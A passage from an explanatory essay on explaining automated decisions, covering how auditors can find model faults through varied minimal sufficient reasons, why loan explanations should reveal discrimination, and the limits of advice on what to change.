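| Find faults in the model | Several minimal reasons that differ as much as possible, with no filter for plausibility | A fault may appear in only one of the reasons, and often in the least plausible | Carter and colleagues found faults in this way with a weaker test of sufficiency. Giving auditors several proven reasons is a proposal. |

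The third row includes the discrimination check because practical advice can hide discrimination. Alice would have got her loan as a man, but an explanation limited to changes she could make would leave that out. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a European federation of consumer organisations, argues that explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge decisions effectively. Alice needs to know that her gender affected the decision so that she can challenge it, even though this doesn't help her to reapply.

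Advice about what to change can also fail for reasons unrelated to how it was selected. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan warn that a change to a feature may not correspond to a separate action in the real world. An applicant who takes a better-paid job to raise their income also resets their time with the employer, which may count against them. The lender may also replace its model before they reapply. It should therefore give a date until which it will honour its advice, or state clearly that it makes no such promise.

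To find faults, an overseer can produce varied minimal reasons by setting aside the features in each reason found and searching the rest, as Carter and colleagues did with their subsets. The search continues as long as a verifier confirms that the remaining features guarantee the decision. For the loan approval, this gives {balance}, {credit} and {age, purpose}, regardless of which is found first. In the photograph where either a ruler or a lesion was enough for a diagnosis of cancer, a provider could show the lesion first, but the next round would find the ruler.

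The procedure can miss reasons that overlap with those already found. If a ruler and a patch of skin were together enough to produce the decision, and so were the lesion and the same patch, setting aside the lesion and patch would stop the search before it found the other pair, because the ruler isn't enough without the patch. An overseer can catch some of these cases by setting aside one feature of a disclosed reason at a time instead of the whole reason. Setting aside only the lesion would leave the patch available, and the search would find the pair that includes the ruler.
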